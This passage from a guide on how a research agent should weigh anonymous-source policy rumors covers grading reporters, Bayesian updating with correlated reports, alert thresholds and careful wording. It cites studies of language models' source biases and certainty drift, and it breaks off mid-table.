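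The directive requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source or a judgment depends on one. The endnote should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form, so an analyst should cite the newsletter that broke a story instead of a newspaper that repeated it. A source descriptor briefly explains whatever affects the source's quality or credibility. It belongs in the main text or, failing that, in the endnote. It may cover the source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, and whether anyone has validated the source. It may also cover how accurate and complete the information is, whether it is still current, and whether deception is possible.

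The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole that covers their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the main judgments, and which meaningfully support or contradict one another.

Another rule that suits agents well is that if a source can change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. News sites often rewrite stories under the same address, so an agent that saves only the address may later find different text there. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, and Federal News Network reported that it covers AI-powered services.

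### Questions to ask about anonymous sources

A research agent can turn the directive's list of factors into questions about any press report with unnamed sources. The table applies those questions to Reuters' November 19, 2025 story about a draft order against state AI laws.

| Question | Answer for the draft order |
|---|---|
| What access did the source have? | Reuters saw the text itself; who supplied it is unknown |
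| Why might the source want this published? | Unknown; Tech Policy Press thought the administration was gauging reaction |
| How often has this reporter been right about this body? | The agent would need to count earlier stories about unsigned White House orders |
| Did the reporter see a document or only hear about it? | Saw it; FedScoop viewed a draft too |
| Could the information already be out of date? | Yes; the draft was marked "predecisional", and the White House put the order on hold two days later |

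To grade a source's access, the agent should look for words that place the source near the decision. "An official who attended the meeting" does this, but "a person familiar with the matter" could be a participant, a lobbyist or someone's former colleague. If the story gives only a description that vague, the agent should record the source's access as unknown.

A source with a motive to leak may still be telling the truth. An official who opposes a plan, for example, may leak a genuine draft to stop it. It is more useful to ask whether the source would benefit from the story even if it were false. The unnamed sources in Punchbowl's story about Anthropic and the stalled Senate bill might benefit in this way, which is a reason to look for the company's account but not to reject the sources' account.

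The agent should judge a reporter by their record on the same institution and the same kind of claim. A reporter who is usually right about bills in Congress may have no contacts at the Commerce Department. The agent should also score only what the reporter claimed. If a story correctly said that officials were considering a plan, it counts as right even if the officials later dropped the plan. A short record is weak evidence, because a reporter who is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of being right three times in a row.

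A reporter who has read a document can quote it, and its supposed author can then confirm or dispute the wording. If the reporter has only heard the document described, the story depends on the source's memory and choice of details. The evidence is strongest when the story publishes the document, because the agent can then read it too.

With these answers, the claim that the draft order existed deserved about a B2 on November 20. FedScoop's story strengthened that claim, but both outlets may have received the text from the same person. The claim that Trump would sign the order deserved a B3 at most.

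### Which sources language models prefer

Models have source preferences of their own, which may not match the grades in an agent's notes. *Whose Facts Win?* measured them in 13 models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and the like. The tables in a pair disagreed on one fact, such as a birth date, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to choose between them, first without any sources and then with an invented source for each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a named person. The measure was

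source preference = probability of an answer with sources − probability of the same answer without sources.

All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one without a source. They typically ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. The models also favored higher-circulation newspapers and social media accounts with more followers.

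Repetition overturned this order. When two social media users supported one answer in two identical tables and a government agency supported the other in one, every model favored the users. Adding the second table shifted the probabilities by an average of 33.9 percentage points. The shift was almost as large, 30.0 points, when both tables came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table shifted the probabilities by only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the government. The models were therefore reacting mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

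You can't reliably predict what a model will do by asking which source it trusts. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant and matched the model's behavior, but in 38 it was significantly the opposite. Offering the option "Can't be answered" didn't help much either. Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without sources, although they couldn't settle the question from the tables alone.

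The researchers reduced the effect of repetition by further training Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They trained it to give the same answers with a repeated table as an unchanged copy of the model gave without the repetition. They also instructed it to consider the credibility of sources. Together, these changes reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced table by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when it competed with a table from a government agency. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The improvement carried over to new types of source, since the training examples had used only newspapers and named people.

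The remedy has been shown to work on one small model with short tables and a forced choice, which is very different from an agent reading news articles. All 13 models are also old by late 2026 standards. For a developer who can't retrain a model, removing repeated text before the model reads it is more practical, as long as the agent records which outlets carried the text.

### An outlet's reputation and its access to the fact

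Generally preferring government sources works well for questions that an official record can settle, but badly for rumors about intentions, because officials know the most about their own plans and may have reasons to hide them. In April 2025, for example, the White House was dismissing a tariff pause the day before Trump announced one. A model also can't safely trust a page just because it carries an agency's name, since anyone can put that name there.

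A newspaper's reputation is similarly limited. It rests on thousands of stories, most of which the newspaper reported itself or drew from public documents, so it is weak evidence about a story the newspaper took from somebody else. For example, Reuters' reputation added no credibility to the tariff alert that Reuters based on CNBC. A trade newsletter with a few thousand readers, on the other hand, may employ the one reporter who speaks to the relevant officials every week.

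Expertise can also matter more than the type of source. *Whose Facts Win?* cites a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Always ranking newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored *Pravda*.

An outlet's reputation is good evidence that its reporters did not invent their sources and that it will correct mistakes, but much weaker evidence that those sources knew the facts. The agent should therefore grade the story's origin, not the best-known outlet that repeated it. If that outlet later adds its own reporting, such as an interview with a different official, the agent should record that reporting as a new source with its own grade.

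## Estimating how likely the rumor is to be true

A grade such as B3 shows what kind of evidence supports a rumor, but not how likely the rumor is to be true. A company deciding whether to keep preparing for a deadline needs that probability. An agent can estimate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

### Bayes' rule and a rumored delay

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Then

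new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To turn odds of *a* to *b* back into a probability, divide *a* by *a* + *b*.

Suppose posts on an industry forum claim that a regulator will delay a rule within the next 30 days. (The example and its numbers are illustrative.) The agent has a log of 100 similar forum rumors, of which 10 came true within 30 days, so the base rate is 10%. A newspaper then reports the coming delay, citing an unnamed official. In the log, newspapers had carried such a report for 80% of the true rumors (8 of 10) and 20% of the false ones (18 of 90). The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the probability to 31%. Counting gives the same answer, since 8 of the 26 rumors that newspapers reported were true.

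The regulator's spokesperson then denies the report. Agencies sometimes deny real plans, so suppose a denial is 50% likely if the delay is coming and 90% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, which lowers the probability of a delay to 20%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum rumor (base rate) | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One newspaper report | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
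| Denial | 0.56 | 2.2 to 9 | 20% |

The denial lowers the probability by about a third, which is far from ruling out the rumor. Whether a 20% probability justifies an alert depends on how much a missed delay would harm the user.

The agent could easily count the newspaper's report twice. If it had taken its 10% only from rumors that a newspaper had reported, that base rate would already include the effect of the report, and multiplying by 4 would be a mistake.

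The result is also only as accurate as the inputs. With a base rate of 5%, the newspaper report would have raised the probability to 17%, and with a base rate of 20%, to 50%. An agent should try several plausible values and give a range if the answers differ much. It can't convert an Admiralty grade directly into a likelihood ratio, because people attach very different probabilities to the same grade.

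### Copies and partly dependent reports

Four other outlets now copy the newspaper's story. They would copy it whether or not it was right, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability before the denial should stay at 31%. An agent that treats all five reports as independent would instead multiply the odds by 4 five times, reach 1,024 to 9, and conclude that the delay is 99% likely. The denial would then lower its estimate only to 98%.

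Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Five reporters might speak to five officials who all heard about the delay at the same meeting. For such cases there is a well-known formula: *k* reports are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reports always err together. The agent then raises the likelihood ratio to the power of that number. At ρ = 0.5, five reports are worth 1.67 independent ones, 4 to the power of 1.67 is about 10, and the odds become roughly 10 to 9.

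| Correlation ρ | Five reports are worth | Probability of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% |

Any number of reports provides at most as much evidence as 1/ρ independent reports. At ρ = 0.5, that limit is two, which would make the delay 64% likely.

The formula goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which studies sources that each estimate a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate. The formula is exact if the sources' errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), have the same spread, and are equally correlated with one another. The paper concentrates on normal errors because the mathematics is tractable and the results should often be a reasonable approximation.

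Reports about a rumor fit these conditions badly. A report that a delay is coming is either right or wrong, some reporters are better than others, and two officials from one office are more likely to share a mistake than two from different ministries. The agent also has to guess ρ. The formula is still useful for showing how much that guess matters. In the example, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the probability from 84% to 37%. The agent will usually improve its estimate more by finding out where the officials got their information than by using a better formula.

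The agent can't determine ρ from the wording of the reports alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Two reports, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a question that started at even odds. That answer is 70% likely to be right if one report copied the other, and 84% likely if they are independent. The reports look identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both.

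A system of several agents can create this problem by itself. Bara had a small Claude model read a short memo about an invented company and estimate its revenue, up to 32 times per memo. After one reading, a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so 94% of the time. Combining 32 readings of the same memo as though they were independent made the range much narrower, and it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Treating readings as independent worked well when 16 readings came from 16 separate memos. Errors in readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72, as one would expect from copies of one model. If five copies of a model read the same leaked draft and agree that a delay is coming, their agreement is still evidence from only one draft.

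### Exact weights for yes-or-no reports

Shao and colleagues calculated exact weights for reports that are either right or wrong. In their model, each source holds a belief that may be mistaken, and its reports usually repeat that belief but sometimes misstate it. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

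| Dependence | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the normal-error formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the extra value comes from the second report. At a dependence of 0.6, it adds the equivalent of 0.243 independent reports, and the third adds only 0.031.

The normal-error formula gives too much weight to reports in the middle of the range, and the error grows as the reports become more reliable. In the delay example, newspapers had reported 80% of the true rumors and 20% of the false ones, which corresponds to a reliability of 80%. With three such reports and a dependence of 0.3, the formula gives the delay a 60% probability, while the exact method gives 50%. This difference is tolerable for a rough estimate, but an agent that uses the formula should treat its answer as somewhat too high.

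### Telling a model to count each source once

A developer might prefer to skip the arithmetic and tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this by telling four models to use only the earliest report from each source in 2,976 invented problems. Each problem had two sources with three reports apiece, and the prompt gave the starting probability and the reports' reliability and dependence. The table shows each model's typical distance from the correct probability, in percentage points, calculated from the study's average squared errors.

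| Model | Separate errors: without → with the instruction | Full dependence: without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | No clear change |

Opus and Sol needed no correction. They obeyed the instruction exactly, so their answers got worse whenever the later reports contained something new.

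Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. It treated three fully dependent reports from one source as about 2.9 independent ones. The instruction corrected that error but caused a larger one when the reports erred separately. It went from harmful to helpful somewhere between a dependence of 0.3 and 0.6.

Luna had the opposite weakness and tended to repeat the starting probability as if it had seen no reports. The instruction helped Luna a little when the reports' errors were independent, even though Luna rarely followed it. Luna's answers matched the rule in 165 of 744 problems, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. Any prompt that got Luna to use some evidence might have helped, although a milder note about dependence made almost no difference in the same problems.

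That note told the models to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It almost never made an answer noticeably worse, but it corrected little of Haiku's overcounting. The strict instruction did harm partly because it relied on each source's earliest report. According to Shao and colleagues, using the majority view among each source's reports would also count each source once, and its average squared error would be less than half as large when the reports' errors were independent.

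A program can remove word-for-word copies, but for partly dependent reports, the developer should test the instruction on the model that will receive it. The earlier test also gave models exact figures for the dependence between reports, which an agent following a rumor lacks. With those figures, Opus and Sol both matched the full-information answer on all 998 problems. In a follow-up that described the dependence only in words, Opus matched it on 319 problems and Sol on 435.

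### Base rates from merger rumors, leaks and threats

Models that read the news often do worse than a plain base rate. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave small language models 500 questions from forecasting sites, 15% of which were resolved yes. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127, while the models scored between 0.159 and 0.250. One model's average forecast rose with the number of articles it found, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. The comparison with the base rate is a little unfair, since nobody knew in advance that the share would be 15%, and larger models would probably do better. But an agent that follows rumors is likely to make the same error, because it looks at a claim precisely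 when many articles are discussing it.

There seems to be no good published count of how often rumors about executive orders, draft laws or agency rules come true. The best comparison is from business news. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) found 501 takeover rumors in major US newspapers from 2000 to 2011 and traced each to the first article that reported it. Within a year, 33% of the target companies had received a public takeover bid.

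Some features of the articles helped predict which rumors would come true. The rumor was more likely to be right if the article gave a price, named possible buyers or described talks as already under way. It was less likely to be right if the article used many words such as "maybe" and "appears", or if the target was a large company with a famous brand. Reporters who specialized in the target's industry were more accurate. The newspaper's age and circulation made no measurable difference, which is another reason to judge the reporter rather than the newspaper. Whether the source was anonymous also made no difference, but 92% of sources were anonymous, so there were few named ones to compare.

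Rumors were more likely to come true when more newspapers covered them on the first day. Some of the other newspapers may have confirmed the story with their own sources, or run it because it looked solid, so this pattern doesn't show that copied reports are evidence.

An agent shouldn't apply the 33% figure for merger rumors to policy rumors. A takeover bid is a single public event, whereas a policy can stall at any of several stages, and officials may leak a plan just to see how people react. Ahern and Sosyura also counted a rumor as false if real merger talks collapsed in private. Under that rule, an accurate report that officials were considering an order would count as false if they never issued it.

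Other collections are closer to policy but measure something else. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023), in *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, examined 368 leaks from unnamed insiders at the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area between 2002 and 2021. In the half hour after a leak, market prices that reflect expected interest rates moved 60–95% more than usual. But the leaks usually didn't bring those prices closer to the eventual decision, while public statements by named policymakers tended to. Ehrmann and colleagues think many leaks came from people in the minority. That would make a leak a poor guide to the decision even if it described the debate accurately, and the study doesn't give the share of leaks that were true. (They published these findings on the ECB's own blog, and a central bank has reasons to want people to ignore leaks.)

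Public threats are another imperfect comparison. According to Bloomberg's *Trump carries out one in four tariff threats* (2026), President Trump followed through on about a quarter of 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between his election in November 2024 and late January 2026. He had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%, some of which were only days old. The threats he abandoned tended to be the most dramatic. All of these threats were on the record, whereas a rumored threat can lead to a tariff only if he first makes the threat and then carries it out.

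The US government also publishes the Unified Agenda, a list of rules that agencies plan to issue, with estimated dates. Agencies don't have to issue the rules on the list, and the dates can be wrong. An agent assessing a rumored delay could sensibly start by comparing old editions with the Federal Register to see how often that agency's rules run late, though this wouldn't show how often rumors are right.

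### Building a base rate from the agent's log

An agent that follows policy for a few months can build a better base rate from its own notes. It should log every rumor when it first appears, with the exact claim, the responsible body, the stage of the policy, the type of source and a deadline. When the deadline passes, it should record whether the claim came true by then, counting a rumor that faded away as one that didn't. If the agent logs only the rumors it later remembers, the log will contain too many that came true, because those get more news coverage.

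An agent could adapt the method of Ahern and Sosyura, who searched a news archive for words such as "rumor", "speculation" and "talks", then worked backward to the first report. For policy rumors, it could search for phrases like "is expected to sign" or "is considering a delay". It should choose the cases before looking up how they ended and use archived copies of the stories.

Small groups need care. If 3 of 20 similar rumors came true, the observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. The agent can steady the estimate by mixing in a larger group. Suppose 10% of all the policy rumors in the log came true. Treating that rate as though it were 10 extra cases, one of them true, gives

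(3 + 1) / (20 + 10) = 13%.

The borrowed cases matter less as the specific group grows. The choice of 10 is a judgment call, and a developer can test other values on older entries in the log.

The base rate should come from this log or another written record, not from a model's recall. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) finds that false but confident recall of past events is the main reason models' forecasts differ from market prices. Models that recognized gaps in their recall did better than models that recalled events incorrectly. An agent that asks a model how often the Commission has delayed a law may get a precise but invented answer.

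Doing simple arithmetic outside the model can also be safer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested three small models and found that giving them all the earlier news along with the latest item didn't reliably improve their revisions. With the earlier news included, two of the models more often changed a forecast that should have stayed the same. An agent can store the current odds, ask the model only about the new evidence, and have a program do the multiplication.

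### How the deadline changes the answer

The probability that the regulator will delay the rule depends on the time frame, because a delay is more likely within a year than within a month. The difference can be large, as the merger rumors show.

| What counts as true | Share of the 501 rumors |
|---|---|
| A bid within 12 months | 33% |
| A bid within 6 months | 27.5% |
| A bid within 1 month | 15.8% |
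| A bid within 1 month, from a buyer the article named | 8.4% |

A base rate for 12 months would therefore be about double what it should be for a 30-day question. Each added detail also lowers the probability, so an agent should estimate the probability of the claim its user cares about, not of a more specific version in the headline.

The probability should also fall the longer a rumor goes unconfirmed. About 21% of merger rumors that hadn't led to a bid after one month did so within twelve months of the rumor, compared with only about 8% of those that still hadn't after six months.

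The same reasoning applies to the rumored delay, which had a 20% probability after the denial. Suppose 20 of the 30 days pass without an announcement. If a real delay were equally likely to be announced on any of the 30 days, the chance of no announcement by now would be one in three. If no delay is coming, that chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore one third, and the probability of a delay falls to about 8%. But if the regulator can only approve a delay at its board meeting on day 25, silence through day 20 is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 20%. An agent should check when the regulator can act before lowering its estimate.

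Models easily overlook a question's deadline when the news is exciting. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked models whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without any news, one model correctly answered no, with 85% confidence. After reading headlines from April and May about a likely rise, it answered yes, with 65% confidence. The headlines were about what might happen, but the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline. This is a single example from models that have since been replaced, and news sometimes helped. GPT-5 got 72% of the politics questions right with news and 64% without it. Restating the deadline next to each new piece of evidence is an easy precaution.

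A report can also be wrong about the date but right about the policy. In November 2025, sources said that Trump might sign the order on state AI laws "as soon as Friday". He signed it more than a week after that report but within 30 days. An agent can avoid much of the confusion between date and policy by giving one probability for the rumored date and another for a later date that still matters to the user.

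### Forecasts and markets that react to the same rumor

A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can be a very good source of probabilities. On the 500 questions that Lu and Zhang used, market prices had a Brier score of 0.074, far better than always predicting the base rate or any of the models. Traders may know about similar cases, the political calendar and the reliability of a particular reporter, and they lose money if they are wrong.

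An agent that starts from a market price can count a news story twice if traders have already read it. Suppose a market put the chance of the delay at 10% before the newspaper story and 31% afterward. If the agent starts from 31% and multiplies the odds by 4 for the story, it gets 64%. It should either start from the price before the story and add the evidence itself, or start from the later price and add only evidence that traders haven't seen. A human forecaster's estimate can cause the same problem, so the agent should note when the forecaster made it and which reports were already public.

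Stock price reactions can partly distinguish true rumors from false ones. In Ahern and Sosyura's data, the target's share price rose by nearly 7% on the day of publication if the rumor later came true and by 3% if it didn't. Investors still gave the rumors too much credence. Over the next ten days, the average target lost 1.4% relative to the market, and the gains on false rumors eventually disappeared. Prices had also risen by about 3% in the 20 trading days before publication for true and false rumors alike, so an early rise did not show that anyone knew whether the rumor was true.

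Those figures are for shares, and prediction markets may react differently, especially small ones where a few traders can move the price. If a price jumps before the agent has found any report, the agent should search for what the traders might have seen. Until it finds a reason, it can treat the jump as weak evidence. It should also read the market's rules, because a contract that pays when the official journal publishes a delay can trade well below one that pays on an announcement, even when traders expect the same delay.

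## Deciding whether to report a rumor and how to word it

Whether an agent should tell its user about a rumor depends on how likely the rumor is to be true and how much harm each possible mistake would do. In the example of the delayed rule, the agent put the chance of a delay within 30 days at 31% after a newspaper reported it, and at 20% after the regulator denied it. The agent has five choices.

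| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Ignore the rumor | It wouldn't matter to the user even if it were true |
| Log it and watch | It would matter, but it is too improbable for an alert |
| Report it as unconfirmed | It is probable enough for an alert, but no official record shows it |
| Ask a person | The decision is close, and somebody can find out more than the agent can |
| State it as fact | The official record shows it |

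An agent should rarely ignore a rumor in the user's own field. Logging it takes almost no effort, and the agent needs records of both true and false rumors to calculate base rates.

### The alert threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the rumor is true, *F* the cost of a false alert, and *M* the cost of missing a true rumor. An alert does harm only if the rumor is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence does harm only if the rumor is true, so its expected cost is *pM*. The alert is the cheaper choice when

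*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a false alert causes the user a loss of 3 units, mostly from wasted meetings, and a missed delay causes a loss of 7, because the company keeps paying for work it could have postponed. The agent should then send an alert if the probability of a delay is above 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%. At 31%, the average loss is 2.07 units with an alert and 2.17 without one, so the agent should send it. At 20%, the average loss is 2.40 with an alert and 1.40 without one, so the agent should log the rumor and keep watching.

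The decision at 31% is very close, and the agent loses little by choosing wrong. If the loss from a missed delay were 6 units instead of 7, the threshold would be 33% and the same rumor would fall below it.

Users may find it hard to quantify how bad a false alert or a missed delay would be, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two. A developer can ask, "How many false alerts would you accept to catch one real delay?" If the answer is *n*, the threshold is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a user who would accept four false alerts should get an alert when the probability of a delay reaches 20%. The question also prepares users for false alerts. With a 30% threshold, up to 70% of the alerts about borderline rumors will be false even if the agent's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

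The threshold also depends on how the agent delivers the news. A line in a weekly digest interrupts nobody, so a false one might do only 1 unit of harm. The threshold for the digest would be 1 / (1 + 7), or 12.5%, so the 20% rumor would belong in it if the digest arrived in time to be useful.

### When to ask a person

Asking the person helps if they can learn something the agent can't, for example by phoning the regulator's press office. An answer that settles the matter avoids the expected loss from the agent's best guess. That loss is 2.07 units for a rumor with a 31% probability, 1.40 at 20%, and 0.14 at 2%. Asking is therefore most useful when the probability is near the alert threshold.

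The agent could also keep searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes an agent that needs one piece of information and can search for it or ask a person who is often busy. The best policy has two limits on the number of failed searches: one for when to ask, and one for when to stop searching while the question is pending. During that wait, another search is worthwhile if it costs less than

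chance of success × (cost of the person's answer + expected cost of waiting).

Suppose another search has a 5% chance of success, and the agent counts the answer to a question as a loss of 4 units and the wait for it as a loss of 6. The search would avoid a loss of half a unit on average, so the agent should put at most half a unit of effort into it. An internal draft rarely has a public record, so the agent should ask about a rumored one early or not at all.

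### Higher thresholds for acting and for stating a fact

A 31% chance of a delay justifies a warning, but not a change of plan. Suppose the company would lose 90 units if it stopped preparing and the rule took effect on time, and 10 units if it kept preparing and the regulator delayed the rule. By the same formula, it should stop preparing only if the probability of a delay is above 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%.

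Some agents can act on a rumor themselves, for instance by moving a deadline in a compliance calendar. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold for an agent that can either act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. It should act only if its probability of being right is at least

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If asking costs 1 unit and an error costs 20, the agent needs to be 95% sure.

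An agent should not state a policy claim as fact just because it is highly probable. If the agent is 97% sure that a president will sign an order tomorrow, it should report the signing as a forecast. It should wait until the official record shows that the president has signed before saying so. It can state as fact that a newspaper has published a story, because it can read the story.

Hedging a claim after an official record confirms it is also an error. Writing that a president "reportedly signed" an order that is already in the Federal Register would wrongly suggest that the signing is in doubt.

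### The dispute over withholding unconfirmed claims

Some argue that an agent should keep all unconfirmed claims out of its reports, because repeating a claim spreads it. The false tariff headline of April 2025 supports this view. Reuters' alert made the claim seem more credible, even though it credited CNBC. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, CNBC's reporters repeatedly said that the White House had not confirmed the news, but only after the network had aired the claim.

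Others argue that an agent should report such claims with clear labels, because users need early warning. A company that heard about the AI Act delay only when it became law would have lost eight months of planning time. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, takes the same position for US intelligence analysts, requiring them to deliver analysis in time for customers to act on it and not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Withholding a rumor may not protect users either, since they could find it elsewhere without the agent's checks.

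The published rules of two news agencies show how each concern works in practice. The Associated Press (2024) allows material from an anonymous source only under three conditions:

- It is information rather than opinion or speculation, and is vital to the report.
- The agency can't get it without granting anonymity.
- The source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge.

The agency also routinely requires more than one source and holds stories while reporters look for another. In rare cases it accepts a single authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question. Reporters must describe an anonymous source as fully as they can, rather than citing just "a source", and explain why the source wanted anonymity.

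The Associated Press's rules for other outlets' anonymously sourced reports are just as strict. Before using one, the AP must try to get the story on the record or at least confirm it through its own reporting. It holds the story if it has doubts. If it runs the story, it credits the original outlet and repeats that outlet's description of the source.

In its handbook of journalism, Reuters (2008) also puts accuracy before speed. It normally wants two or three sources for anonymous information, and a supervisor must approve any story based on a single anonymous source. But Reuters also considers it part of its job to alert clients to news that affects their business, even when a rival reported it. If another outlet's report is significantly moving a market, Reuters must immediately publish a story that explains the move, names the outlet, and states that Reuters has not confirmed the report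 and is checking it. The reporter must have seen the report personally, because a trader may be wrong about what it said.

Reuters allows a story about an unverified rumor if a market is moving rapidly and violently. A second reporter must check the rumor in the meantime, and the story should describe it vaguely to avoid making it more credible. Reuters' *Standards & Values*, a later statement of its principles, keeps the exception for violent market moves. An agent writing for a single client shouldn't copy the vague description, because the client needs to know exactly what the claim is.

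Much of the difference between the agencies comes from their audiences. Reuters sends its first item about a rival's market-moving report only to clients with its trading screens, who can already see prices changing, and may send a later version to general news outlets. An agent can also consider who will read its report. A private alert to a user who asked for early warning reaches few people, so a labeled report is usually the right choice. A false alert on a public page that other agents can read may mislead many people, so the threshold for reporting should be higher there, and the stricter Associated Press rules are the better model.

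Neither agency's rules apply fully to research agents, because a reporter who holds a story can telephone officials to check it. Most agents can only read, so holding a claim usually means waiting until somebody else confirms it. An agent that reported only what it had confirmed itself would almost never give early warning.

### Likelihood and confidence

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers. ODNI therefore gives analysts two sets of seven terms for likelihood and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

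| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the delay's 31% probability made it "unlikely", although it was worth an alert. A user who sees only the word may dismiss the warning, so the agent should add the number. The number also helps when the probability is 20%, the boundary between two terms.

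The directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. Someone who tosses a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. But an agent that gives a rumor a 50% chance because it knows almost nothing should have low confidence in that figure, which a single new report could change a lot.

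Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. "We have high confidence that a delay is possible" could sound like a delay is highly likely. The directive doesn't define levels such as "high confidence", so it is better for an agent to give the reason in a separate sentence, such as "This estimate is rough because it rests on one unnamed official." Analysts should also identify signs that would change their judgment. For a policy rumor, that usually means the next official step.

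### A bad and a good wording

Suppose the newspaper has reported the delay, four outlets have copied the story, and the regulator has not yet responded. A careless agent might write:

> Regulator reportedly set to delay rule, multiple outlets confirm.

"Reportedly" hides the origin, "set to" implies that the regulator has decided, and "multiple outlets confirm" presents four copies as evidence. A better alert would be:

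> One newspaper, citing an unnamed official, reported on Tuesday that a delay to the rule is planned. The regulator has not announced one. Four other outlets carry the story, but all took it from the newspaper. At 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the regulator's website and the official journal showed no proposal or notice of a delay, and a search found no second source. A delay within 30 days is unlikely (about 31%). The current deadline stands. A notice in the official journal would confirm a delay, and the board's meeting on the 25th is its last chance to approve one this month.

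The better version includes the rumor's origin, the policy's current stage, what the agent checked, what is still missing, and what would settle the matter. It also states that the deadline still applies, which prevents the most harmful misunderstanding.

Reuters tells reporters to put a weak or doubtful source at the start of a story, never to write "sources" when they have only one, and not to base a story on unspecified "reports". It also discourages the phrase "it was not known", which often means only that the reporter doesn't know.

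Even an alert of only a few words has room for a source. Reuters asks for one or two words of sourcing and gives the example "POMPEY DEAD - SENATE SPOKESMAN". In separate guidance, the Associated Press requires attribution in the same sentence as the claim, just before or after it.

### How often models change the certainty of a text

Careful wording helps only if later rewrites preserve it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make a text sound more or less certain when they should preserve its meaning. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of the New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

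Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its new version, both unlabeled, and judged which sounded more certain. It made each comparison twice, once in each order. To test this judge, the researchers showed 240 pairs to 129 people. These people often disagreed with one another, but the model's judgments matched their average opinion better than a typical individual's did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34).

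| Share of outputs with changed certainty | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

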